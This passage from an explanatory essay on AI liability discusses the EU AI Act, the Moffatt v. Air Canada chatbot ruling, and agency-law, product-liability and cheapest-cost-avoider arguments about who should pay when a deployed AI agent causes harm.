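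The Act does better on tracing, because it requires an identifiable provider and competent overseers, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. But tracing requires the same person to understand the system and be responsible for it, and the Act often links understanding and responsibility only through documents. The developer's engineers understand the model, while the recruiter understands the job and signs the rejections. If the recruiter can't understand what the assistant is capable of, naming them as overseer doesn't meet the condition and only makes them a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

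### Air Canada's chatbot

The Act mainly aims to prevent harm and punish breaches. It gives people harmed by AI no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, though other laws may. In a small Canadian case, a tribunal ruled on compensation after a company tried to deny responsibility for its software.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page on the site, which said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal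 rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. The tribunal also saw no reason why he should have trusted one part of the website more than another. This is a sensible rule for customers, who usually know only the company they dealt with. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple. The airline ran the website, set the fare policy and could have checked the website against the policy. The retail chain has much less control over how the hiring assistant ranks people. A rule holding the deployer responsible would also not have helped Shambaugh, who couldn't find the deployer.

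### Who should pay

Lawyers have long had rules for people who act through others. In these rules, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a *principal*, such as an employee acting for an employer. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply them to AI agents, using US law. Applied to the hiring assistant, their analysis gives an applicant several possible claims:

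- *Negligent selection*: the chain chose the assistant without reasonable checks.
- *Negligent supervision*: the chain failed to monitor or control it reasonably.
- *Vicarious liability*: the chain answers for the assistant's wrongs as it would for an employee's, even if it was careful itself.
- *Product liability*: the assistant was defective, and the applicant can claim against any company in the supply chain, often without proving carelessness.

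The comparison with employees is imperfect. A principal-agent relationship requires both sides to agree to it, and Gabison and Xian doubt that current AI agents can. This is one reason many legal scholars prefer product liability, which would place more of the cost on the companies that make the agent.

An economic argument supports the same conclusion. Placing liability on the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply gives that party a reason to prevent it. Suppose the biased rankings cost applicants 10,000 euros a year. The software company could prevent this with a 1,000-euro alert for changed data formats, while the retail chain would need a 4,000-euro manual audit. The software company should then be liable, because it would rather pay for the alert than for the harm. Users often can't see a defect or change how the agent works, so a provider will often be able to prevent the harm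 most cheaply.

Providers object that they can't foresee how customers will deploy an agent, and so can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian suggest letting the companies divide the risk by contract, once the law has made clear who is liable if they don't. That could work between the software company and the retail chain. But the applicants are not parties to the contract, so it should not reduce what they can claim.

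A deeper difficulty is that several parties may each be able to prevent the same harm, as at PocketOS. After the harm, a court would have to work out which precaution was cheapest, using information held by parties that have reasons to distort it. Sometimes the best solution also requires two parties to act. If a 300-euro alert from the software company works only together with a 300-euro check by the retail chain, making one of them solely liable leaves the other with little reason to do its part.

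One answer is to let the victim claim the whole loss from any liable company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does this and treats software as a product. However, it covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not help a rejected applicant or a company that lost its business records.

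For losses like these, it seems fairest to make the company the victim dealt with pay first, as in Moffatt's case, and let it recover the money from whoever could have prevented the harm more easily. The victim then doesn't have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault. This approach would be hard on a small deployer whose supplier's terms exclude liability, since few bakeries can renegotiate a contract with a model developer. The written agreements under Article 25 would not solve this, because they must cover information, access and assistance but need not cover who pays.
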